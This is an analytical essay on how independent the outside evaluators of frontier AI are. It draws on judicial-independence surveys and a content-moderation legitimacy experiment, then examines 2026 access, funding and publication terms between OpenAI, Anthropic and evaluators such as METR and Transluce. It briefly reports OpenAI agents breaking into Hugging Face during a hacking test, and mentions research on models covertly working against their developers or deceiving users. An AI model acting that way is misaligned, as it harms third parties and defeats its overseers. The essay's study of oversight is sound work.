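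The polls also cover different things. Quinnipiac's respondents endorsed standards, which somebody still has to apply. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about a regulator that can punish companies, while Fathom asked about private bodies and about experts. Small changes of subject can make the public look inconsistent. Fathom's 56% for independent experts suggests that people favour expertise, yet TechRound also reports a British poll of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, in which only 20% wanted to leave decisions about AI in public services to technical specialists and 52% wanted public involvement. A campaigner could cite either result alone as what the public wants, but the two are compatible, since people may want specialists to write safety rules and still want a say in whether their hospital uses AI.

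In the Nesta poll, 40% of respondents trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, less than half the support that the Ada Lovelace Institute found for an independent regulator. The Nesta question was about real institutions, but it concerned their use of AI, not their oversight of it.

### Does belief follow fact?

European courts are a good test of whether strong legal protection makes people believe an institution is independent. In European Union countries with more of the laws that lawyers recommend for protecting judges, citizens tend to think their judges are less independent.

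General social trust, the belief that most people can be trusted, may explain this pattern, though political incentives and differences between legal systems do not. Countries with more social trust tend to have fewer formal rules protecting judges, and their judges tend to be more independent in practice. This can make protective laws look harmful even if they help.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten high-trust countries and ten low-trust ones, and that a law always raises perceived independence by half a point on a ten-point scale. Two of the high-trust countries have passed it and score 8, while the other eight score 7.5. Eight of the low-trust countries have passed it and score 4.5, while the other two score 4. The ten countries with the law then average 5.2, and the ten without it average 6.8. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the law lowers perceived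 independence by 1.6 points, even though it raised the score of every country that passed it.

*Independence of judges* (van Dijk, van Tulder and Lugten, 2016) used a survey of 5,878 judges from 20 European countries to compare how independent judges thought their country's judiciary was with scores for its formal safeguards. Judges in places with a stronger legal basis for independence, such as a guarantee in the constitution, tended to think their judiciary less independent. The correlation was −0.42 across 22 judiciaries, counting the United Kingdom's three legal systems separately, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship.

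The relationship changed when the researchers separated the ten older democracies from the twelve newer ones (the former communist countries, Spain and Portugal). It was positive in the newer democracies (0.41) and strongly negative in the older ones (−0.85). Protection for court funding had a strong positive correlation with judges' beliefs in the older democracies (0.79) and a weak negative one in the newer (−0.20). With so few countries, chance could easily have produced a correlation of 0.41, but it is much less likely to have produced 0.79 or −0.85.

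Van Dijk and colleagues suggest reasons why safeguards might have little connection, or a negative one, with belief in independence. A country may introduce safeguards because its judges are not independent. It may adopt them as window dressing, for instance to satisfy the European Union during negotiations for entry. Or the safeguards may be real but too recent for people to have noticed a change. Each reason could apply to an AI regulator. A government that gives its regulator an elaborate charter after a scandal might well have a better charter than its neighbours and a more suspicious public.

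Citizens' beliefs about judicial independence appear to have some basis, because they resemble the beliefs of judges, who know first-hand what pressures they face. The correlation between the two groups' views was 0.77 in the older democracies and 0.49 in the newer ones. In the newer democracies, 9% of judges said that somebody had put them under inappropriate pressure over a case in the previous two years, compared with 3% in the older democracies. Judges in the newer democracies were also more likely to believe that judges in their country had taken bribes (16% against 3%). Citizens there were more suspicious too, rating their courts' independence at 4.5 out of 10 on average, against 7.8 in the older democracies.

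Across all 22 judiciaries, the correlation was 0.85, higher than in either group alone. Much of this correlation comes from the wide gap between the older and newer democracies, which differ in many ways besides their courts. The correlations within each group are very uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.27 to 0.94 for the older democracies and about −0.12 to 0.83 for the newer ones, so the difference between the two groups' correlations may be due to chance.

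The data have other weaknesses. The share of judges who answered the survey ranged from 3% to 57% across countries, and was lower where judges thought themselves less independent. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that judges in newer democracies may have doubted that they could answer honestly, despite being promised anonymity. The score for citizens also includes ratings by business executives. This problem seems minor, because the correlation between judges' ratings and those of the general public alone was between 0.72 and 0.77, depending on the type of court.

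Better data of the same kind would still leave questions open. Judges and citizens may agree because they read the same newspapers. General social trust could make both groups think well of the courts, whatever the courts do. Public trust could also help keep courts independent, since politicians may hesitate to attack judges whom the public trusts. A correlation between national averages also does not show that people who know more about their own courts have more accurate beliefs.

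### When insiders and outsiders disagree

A correlation also ignores the level of each group's scores. If every citizen in Europe lowered their rating by three points, the correlation with judges' ratings would not change. Later surveys, which van Dijk (2021), in *Perceptions of the Independence of Judges in Europe*, brings together, reveal a large difference in level. These are average scores out of 10 for the independence of judges in 2019:

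| | Judges | Lawyers | Public | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 countries | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Sweden | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Germany | 8.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Latvia | 6.5 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Italy | 8.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Slovakia | 8.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Italian and Swedish judges gave almost the same score, but the Italian public's score was nearly three points below the Swedish public's. Part of the general gap between judges and citizens may come from the method, because judges and lawyers chose a number from 0 to 10, while the public and companies chose among verbal answers from "very good" to "very bad". Van Dijk converted these answers to numbers, counting "don't know" as 5. This difference in method cannot explain why the gap is four points in Italy and little more than one in Sweden.

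Van Dijk offers two explanations for why judges rate their independence higher than the public does, without deciding between them. Judges may be a complacent, closed community that overrates itself, or they may do their job well while disappointed litigants, hostile politicians and the media give the public a false picture. There is some sign of complacency in the judges' own ratings. On average, judges in the 17 countries rated their own independence at 8.9 and that of their country's judges in general at 8.2, but they cannot all be more independent than their colleagues. Lawyers, who see judges at work and have less reason to flatter them, gave scores between those of the judges and the public. This suggests that the truth may lie somewhere in between, though losing cases may also bias lawyers' ratings.

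The staff of an AI evaluator could make the judges' mistake of dismissing the public's doubts as ignorance, because they know how hard they tried to be fair. A survey of people who watch evaluators closely but don't work for them, such as outside researchers or the engineers whose models they test, would help check both the staff's view and the public's.

Few citizens have direct knowledge of judges. In the average country, about 6% had been involved in a dispute that went to court in the previous two years, so most people's opinions of judges come from the media, politicians and acquaintances. Education also makes a difference, but its direction varies by country. In Sweden, where judges and lawyers rate judicial independence highly, people who stayed in education past the age of 20 rated judges' independence at 7.6, while those who left school by about 15 rated it at 5.5. In Romania, the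 more educated group gave a lower rating than the less educated group, 4.2 compared with 5.3. Across countries, the views of highly educated people correlated more strongly with those of judges (0.69) than the views of people with little education did (0.35).

Educated people may be better informed about the courts. The courts may also treat them better, in which case each group could be describing its own experience accurately. Either way, less educated people in very different countries gave their courts similar scores, rating independent courts only slightly higher. Publishing more evidence of independence may therefore mainly affect people who already follow the subject.

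The public does not seem to separate the elements of independence either. In another European survey, people said how much their country needed to improve access to independent courts, the independence of judges, respect for court rulings and politians' restraint in criticising judges. At country level, the answers correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Van Dijk concludes that people have a rough idea of how independent their courts are but no opinion about the details. If people see AI oversight in the same way, few will notice whether an evaluator's director serves a fixed term. They will have one general impression of the organisation, which a scandal in any part of it could damage.

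### Behaviour probably counts for more than rules

People may be fairly sensible to take little interest in formal rules. Buhlmann and Kunz found that, across a range of countries, individuals had more confidence in the justice system where judges were more independent. Their beliefs seemed to come from real events and experiences, not from constitutional rules. Hayo and Voigt (2024), in *Judicial Independence*, use worldwide data from 1950 to 2018 to show that judges very commonly have less independence in practice than the constitution grants them. Citizens will therefore often get a more accurate picture by watching what happens to judges who rule against the government than by relying on the constitution.

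Hayo and Voigt also find that the gap between judges' legal and actual independence tends to shrink as press freedom increases and to widen with corruption. A free press could help by making it riskier to interfere with judges and by letting the public know when somebody does. They note evidence that law and practice are linked in the long term. Formal protection may therefore influence belief slowly and indirectly, by changing how an institution behaves in ways that people then notice.

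Visible financial ties may have a quicker effect. In some American states voters elect judges, who have to raise money for their campaigns. Van Dijk cites Benesh, who found that Americans had more confidence in state courts where judges did not have to win elections. He also cites Cann and Yates, who found that judicial elections and campaign contributions reduced support for the courts. States with elected judges may differ from the others in ways these studies missed. But campaign money is easy to see and understand, like the fee a developer pays an auditor. Cann and Yates also found that people who knew more about the legal system saw the courts as less legitimate, so more information does not always improve people's opinion of an institution.

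An experiment would give a clearer answer than a comparison of states or countries. Researchers could show every participant the same report on an AI system and vary only the description of the evaluator. Each participant would be randomly assigned to read that the developer had paid for the report, that a public fund had paid for it, or that the developer could have blocked its publication. Differences in trust between the groups would then come from the descriptions. The same design could test whether people notice fixed terms of office and conflict-of-interest rules.

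### The pull of the verdict

People also judge an overseer by whether they like its decisions. In the European surveys, 20% of citizens with recent experience of a court case rated the independence of judges "very bad", compared with 11% of those without it. Citizens with recent experience were also more likely to answer "very good", at 13% against 10%. Van Dijk attributes these more extreme ratings to winning and losing, although the surveys did not record who had won. A Dutch survey of court users, which did record this, found that 90% of those who had received or expected a favourable judgment were satisfied with the judiciary's performance, compared with 62% of those who had received or expected an unfavourable one.

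The Dutch litigants had something at stake. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether verdicts have a similar effect on bystanders. It studied content moderation, in which a social media company decides whether a post breaks its rules and should come down. The researchers recruited 93 American Facebook users through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

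The researchers began with 58 real posts that might count as incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. They asked a separate group whether each post should come down and kept nine that sharply divided opinion. Each participant in the main experiment then saw four posts, each with a decision to remove it or leave it up. One decision supposedly came from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from a panel of experts and one from a jury of Facebook users. In fact, the researchers had chosen the decisions at random, which participants learned only at the end.

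After each decision, participants rated five statements on a five-point scale. The statements covered satisfaction with how the decision-maker handled the case, its trustworthiness, its fairness and impartiality, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have authority over such decisions. Pan and colleagues added the ratings into a single score for perceived legitimacy, with a 20-point range.

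The expert panel scored highest, 1.81 points above the algorithm and 1.68 above the jury. Its lead of 1.02 points over the contractors was too small to rule out chance, and no other pair differed clearly. The researchers had expected independence to help both the experts and the jury, and the jury to do best because it was also democratic.

Agreement with the decision mattered much more than who made it. Participants rated how far the decision matched their own view of the post, and moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised the legitimacy score by about 7.4 points. Each step on the five-step agreement scale added 1.87 points, slightly more than the difference between the experts and the algorithm. On these estimates, a participant would score an expert panel they completely disagreed with between five and six points lower than an algorithm they completely agreed with.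 Agreement had about the same effect for all four decision-makers, so despite their better reputation, the experts lost about as much legitimacy as the others when people disliked the result.

Two features of the design probably made this effect larger. Pan and colleagues deliberately chose divisive posts, and people may care less about the outcome in ordinary cases. The legitimacy score also included satisfaction with how the decision-maker had handled the case, which is close to a measure of agreement. The makeup of the score can't fully explain the effect, because the results were similar when the researchers analysed the five statements separately. The random decisions are a strength of the experiment, since whether a participant agreed with the contractor or the experts depended partly on chance. Many participants explained their ratings entirely by the post and the decision they had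 seen, without knowing that the decision was no evidence about the people or software supposedly responsible.

### How much credit independence earns

Participants also explained their choices of the most and least trustworthy decision-maker, and the most and least impartial. Few gave independence as a reason for a favourable choice. Two of the 25 people who named the expert panel as most impartial mentioned its independence from the platform, and one of the 16 who chose the jury mentioned the jury's. The most common reason for trusting the experts was their training and knowledge, followed by the belief that several people together are less biased than one. Across the whole sample, 42% expressed some version of this belief about groups.

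Pan and colleagues conclude that independence was probably not a major influence on perceived legitimacy. That may understate its importance, because participants noticed when it was missing. A quarter of them thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and 16% worried that the company could program its biases into the algorithm. Only 2% had such concerns about the experts, and 2% about the jury. Among the 31 people who named contractors as the least trustworthy, 12 gave the platform's influence as a reason. An overseer, such as an evaluator, might therefore gain little trust by refusing a developer's money but lose a great deal by taking it.

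Being seen as impartial was not enough to earn trust either. Just over half of the participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, usually because it had no beliefs or agenda. Yet 34% chose it as the least trustworthy, mainly because they thought it lacked human understanding or performed badly. More people named the expert panel as most trustworthy (41%) than as most impartial (28%). People seem to want an overseer who can do the job and has no stake in the result.

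These percentages come from a small group that was whiter and better educated than the American public. The descriptions of the four decision-makers were short, and participants did not learn who had picked the experts or who paid them. The phrase "expert panel" may therefore have let people imagine a good version of the institution, as "independent regulator" did in the opinion polls. One sceptical participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?" People might view a real panel with named members quite differently.

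### Why the same verdict can divide people further

Judging an overseer by its verdict is reasonable to some extent, though it may look irrational, because a person who is already fairly sure of the right answer can use it to test the overseer. For example, the invented AI evaluator from earlier fails 5% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones if it is independent, but fails everything if it is biased against industry. Suppose it fails a new system. Before the verdict, an enthusiast thought the system was 90% likely to be safe, a sceptic thought it was only 10% likely to be safe, and each saw a 50% chance that the evaluator was biased.

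The enthusiast should now put the chance of bias at about 88%, because she had good reason to think the system was safe, and an independent evaluator would probably have passed it. The sceptic should put it at about 55%, because he expected an independent evaluator to fail the system too. The enthusiast's confidence in the system falls only from 90% to 83%. If she had been certain that the evaluator was independent, it would have fallen to 33%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same verdict, and they now disagree about the evaluator as well as the system.

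The effect depends on how strongly people already feel about the issue. Many will have no firm opinion about whether a model can, say, help somebody make a weapon, so they have less reason to judge the evaluator by its answer. Content moderation is different, because most people can read a post and quickly form a view of it. But some disputes about AI also concern values, such as how much risk is acceptable, and people may hold those views as firmly as their views on a Facebook post.

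An overseer cannot solve the problem by giving popular verdicts, because where opinion is divided, a decision that pleases one side will offend the other. An overseer that follows the majority has also stopped judging the evidence. But it can give people other information to judge it by. If the enthusiast had known who paid the evaluator and how often it passed similar systems, she might have started with a 5% suspicion of bias. After the evaluator failed the system, her suspicion would have risen to about 28%, and her confidence in the system would have fallen to about 49%. The verdict would have changed her mind a good deal, though she would still doubt it somewhat.

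Institutions with a long record also benefit from what political scientists call diffuse support, a reserve of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they dislike. Van Dijk cites research in the Netherlands in which citizens thought sentences too lenient but still wanted judges to be independent. Pan and colleagues give the example of the US Supreme Court, which in effect decided the 2000 presidential election. Compliance was swift, and researchers found no measurable fall in the court's standing. Other research they cite suggests that this goodwill has limits, because outcomes affect the court's legitimacy more among people with strong moral convictions about the issue.

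The Supreme Court had been giving judgments for two centuries before that case. Most AI evaluators are only a few years old, and a controversial verdict may be the first thing many people hear about them.

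## How independent are the outside evaluators of frontier AI?

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested frontier models with little view of what happened inside the companies that built them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked this way since it tested GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers took no part. An evaluator with this limited access can see what a model does in a test but learns much less about how the company trains it, how employees use it before release, or what they do when it misbehaves.

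Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill that gap. But they depend on the developer more than other evaluators do, because it grants them on-site access and has a say in what they can publish.

### How the companies came to promise access

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR. Mother Jones reports that the researchers initially had two days on site, later extended to six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

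The attack alarmed the public, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

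The companies and the evaluators still had to agree on terms. OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September, one of which gives the company time to fix problems the assessors find before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. On 14 October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

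OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers during this period. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. The cause of the dismissals is disputed. thezvi says the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether that justified them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as a sign of what goes wrong when AI companies oversee themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he may be inclined to sympathize with the researchers.

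OpenAI dismissed three employees over information shared with outsiders. Even if it had good grounds, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced its first four arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which will study whether models could covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it runs.

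In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, except that a detail about interviews comes from Mother Jones. The other terms come from the parties' announcements, as quoted or described by thezvi, Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A dash means none of these accounts gives the term.

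| | Access | Duration | Who picks staff and interviewees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
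| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — (a second, broader assessment awaits agreement on its scope) | — | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and the researchers they talk to | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
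| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | — | — | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will also publish what it learns |

Apollo's rules on interviews are particularly restrictive. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also prevent employees who are not on the list from discussing a problem with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

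Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for approving team members, choosing interviewees and giving each assessor different terms, and argues that an independent investigation would not leave the company with the final say on so much. The magazine discloses that its publisher, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI for alleged copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. The lawsuit is a reason to check the criticism against other sources, but they support much of it. Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages. All three dismissed researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

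OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors have deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

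Both sides' main claims are compatible, since the assessors will see things no outsider has seen before but much less than an employee would. The choice of questions may be a more serious limit. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can set its own priorities within one training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. An evaluator could answer every question honestly and still tell the public little if the company had excluded the awkward ones.

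A developer's power to approve an evaluator's staff is easier to defend, because people who will see secret models need a security check. Transluce's agreement allows OpenAI to screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but OpenAI could also use these grounds to exclude a known critic. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. It would also help readers to know whether OpenAI had rejected any of Transluce's staff, and why.

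### Anthropic's arrangements with METR and Accenture

Anthropic has gone further with METR than OpenAI has. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted content.

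Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the top tier, which has employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

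Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture is a commercial firm with clients that use AI. An outsider judging its independence would want to know how much Anthropic pays it and how much other business the two do together.

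Anthropic says an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on that company financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators may struggle to meet the operational criterion because they work on the company's premises and use its equipment. Anthropic also decides who meets its criteria. Reuters reports that experts are concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

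### Fees and free computing

METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations or risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others give it access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for using a model. METR needs some of this for testing, but it also uses the tokens for research and engineering, so they have some value to it beyond the evaluations. Transluce is also taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace.

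Refusing payment removes the tie that outsiders notice most easily, though Pan and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may earn an evaluator little trust.

Some evaluators accept payment from the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that these contracts can create a conflict of interest. In the same report, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposed that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators. Her comparison explains how a fee could influence a verdict, but neither she nor Bauer-Kahan gave an example of a fee that changed a finding about a frontier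 model.

Funding can also damage trust when the public learns about it late. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch did not disclose this until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch then acknowledged that its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. It said that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on them.

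Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement or that Epoch favoured the company. The late disclosure still gave people a reason to doubt a result that may have been sound, and they could not check the agreement. If Epoch had named its funder at launch, readers would probably have been cautious about the score, but they would not have had to wonder what else Epoch had left out.

### Donors and owners

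Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies need other funding. METR relies on donations and reported in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is enough for it to operate without developers' fees, but it raises the question of where the donors' money comes from.

The critic Joe Bak-Coleman argues that much of the money behind evaluators comes from people who profit from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps connections among AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then help create evaluators. Many of these charities are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has given heavily to work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman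 asks whether readers would trust an environmental watchdog if investors in BP and Shell had funded it through a charity.

His map shows ties but not that they altered any findings, and he says his point is about the structure rather than anyone's actions or intentions. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Those donors would gain less personally from a lenient report, although the charity might still have less to give away if the shares fell.

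The oil comparison also leaves out a possible opposing motive. People who fund evaluators because they fear an AI catastrophe may welcome alarming findings, even ones that hurt their investments. An outsider who knew about both motives would not know which way to correct for bias, and might discount both passing results and warnings. The broader concern that evaluators share an outlook would remain even if donors sold all their shares.

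Goodfire is funded by investors rather than donors. Anthropic invested in April 2025, so OpenAI's main rival may still own part of one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Having refused that much money, Goodfire is probably not desperate to please OpenAI. But an outsider could imagine it being too harsh on OpenAI to help Anthropic, or too lenient in case OpenAI renews the offer. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which would make independence less important. If Goodfire is there mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find faults, it is more like a consultant than an auditor, and the public should not treat its presence as an independent check.

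### Job moves and job offers

Few people understand how frontier models work, and many of those who do have worked at the companies that build the models. Evaluators and developers therefore recruit from each other.

Bak-Coleman documents several moves of this kind. The head of Guidelight, another member of the forum, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A researcher left OpenAI for METR and later contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. A consultant advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, and the company credited the consultant as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. The consultant later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. This case resembles what accountants call a self-review threat.

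None of these examples shows that a former job changed a result. Past employment could also influence people in either direction, since some leave a company because they admire another employer and others leave in disgust. A pending job offer is more worrying because the evaluator could lose it. An outsider would reasonably worry more about someone who hopes to start at OpenAI next month than about someone who left three years ago.

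OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period, which delays moves between evaluator and developer, deals with job offers better than disclosure does, provided it is long enough to make it hard for a developer to return a favour with a job. But if evaluators cannot move to a developer for a year or two, some talented people will go straight to the developer.

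### Personal ties

People who work on AI safety often know one another. The ties that could matter include family relationships, friendships, past work together and shared board members. Bak-Coleman points out, for example, that a board member and former chief operating officer of METR had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

Ties between evaluators matter as well as ties to developers, because they affect how well one evaluator can check another. If Transluce confirmed a finding by METR, an outsider who knew of their connection might count this as somewhat less than two independent opinions. The concern is stronger when an evaluator has to judge the work of a close friend at a developer. Accountants call this a familiarity threat, and it can arise without anyone intending a favour.

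There is no public evidence that a friendship or family connection has changed a finding. Such evidence would be hard to find because people rarely record that they were lenient towards a friend. Personal ties are also difficult to disclose fairly. An organisation can usually tell readers enough by stating that a team member has a close relative at the company, without naming the relative or describing the relationship. Friendships have no clear boundary, so requiring evaluators to disclose all of them would be unworkable in a field this small. Removing the person from the relevant part of the assessment often makes more sense than publishing details.

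### The hope of being let back in

Even an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a company may need its permission to do the work. METR could test DeepSeek's models without the developer's involvement, but nobody can inspect OpenAI's internal training records without OpenAI's cooperation. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," and she asks what they avoid saying as a result.

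The terms of the current agreements give evaluators an incentive to avoid harsh reports, even without any threat from the companies, because a harsh report might make the next negotiation harder. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will also write its first report while the terms of its second, a broader assessment planned for early 2027, are still open. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the current review.

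Bauer-Kahan's quotation is the best evidence that evaluators feel this pressure, but it is second-hand and the evaluators are anonymous. It shows that they are cautious about what they say, but it doesn't identify a specific finding that anyone softened. Evaluators may also soften their work earlier, when they decide which tests to propose, and the report may then contain no sign of it.

METR's dealings with Anthropic are evidence to the contrary. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on a survey of how people used its model. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Five months later,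 Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

Criticism evidently did not end METR's relationship with Anthropic, but METR may be unusual. It is well known, and refusing it access soon after an unfavourable review could have embarrassed Anthropic. A small evaluator with one client could not count on the same treatment.

### Control of publication

Control over what evaluators publish is the only form of influence with a documented effect on their reports. So far it has limited the evidence that readers can see, though METR says its own conclusions have not been affected.

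In one small example, METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test the dangers of its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. The review originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, which helped show how far OpenAI had followed METR's advice to set clear criteria for its danger thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison, which METR did. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and made no other material edits. Still, readers lost some information about how OpenAI had responded to criticism, which the public might want from an outside reviewer.

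Transluce has accepted a wider restriction and cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If it found that one of these models deceived its users, it could not tell the public. The restriction covers good results as well as bad ones, so readers can't infer anything from Transluce's silence. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. The committee might act on the findings, but the public would have to trust that it had.

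Companies have legitimate reasons to redact parts of a report that could reveal a security weakness or help a competitor train a better model. But outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction was made for a good reason. An evaluator who has seen the hidden passage can warn them when the company has gone too far, if it is allowed to announce and criticise redactions. METR has this right at Anthropic. Transluce can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its own. Readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgment for these warnings, so redaction makes the evaluator's other ties matter more.

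### AEF-1 and its loopholes

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set common rules in *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Evaluators complete an accompanying checklist to show readers the conditions they worked under. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Two provisions bear most directly on independence. Section 2.2 requires that the system provider (the company whose AI is being evaluated) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. It also has more specific items, including one on equity stakes and one on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

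Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. The wording he quotes supports some of his charges better than others.

Bak-Coleman's complaint about employment is largely right. The question covers only people who work for both sides at the same time, so a person who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back, and PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. But Bak-Coleman goes too far when he suggests that AEF-1 would treat such a person as independent, because the general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to include a recent job or a pending offer. However, evaluators have to recognise these conflicts without a question to prompt them, and people are often poor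 judges of their own conflicts.

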